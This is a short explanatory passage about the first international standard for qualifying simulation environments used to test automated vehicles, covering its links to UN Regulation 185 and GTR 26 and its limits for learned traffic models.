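The University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work on the standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that qualification covers the simulation environment's performance, how it is developed and how people use it. For simulated traffic, an assessor could reasonably examine how closely the cars behave like real drivers, how the developer tested changes to the traffic model, and whether a particular test stays within situations where the model works.

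The ISO standard supports two new United Nations rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. These require manufacturers to provide safety evidence from virtual, track and real-world tests, and to show that their test environments are credible. Following the standard can support an application for approval under Regulation 185, but manufacturers must still meet the regulation's requirements.

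The standard's scope excludes validating individual simulation models and evaluating the driving system's performance. ISO gives sensors and vehicle dynamics as examples of individual models, but a learned traffic model probably counts as one too. If so, qualifying the simulation environment as a whole would not replace validating its traffic separately. Qualifying the environment also would not show that the vehicle is safe.

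The standard may also need to be updated to cover learned simulators. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, an autonomous vehicle developer that contributed to the standard, welcomed it but told Highways News that he looked forward to seeing it cover the latest advances in simulation methods.
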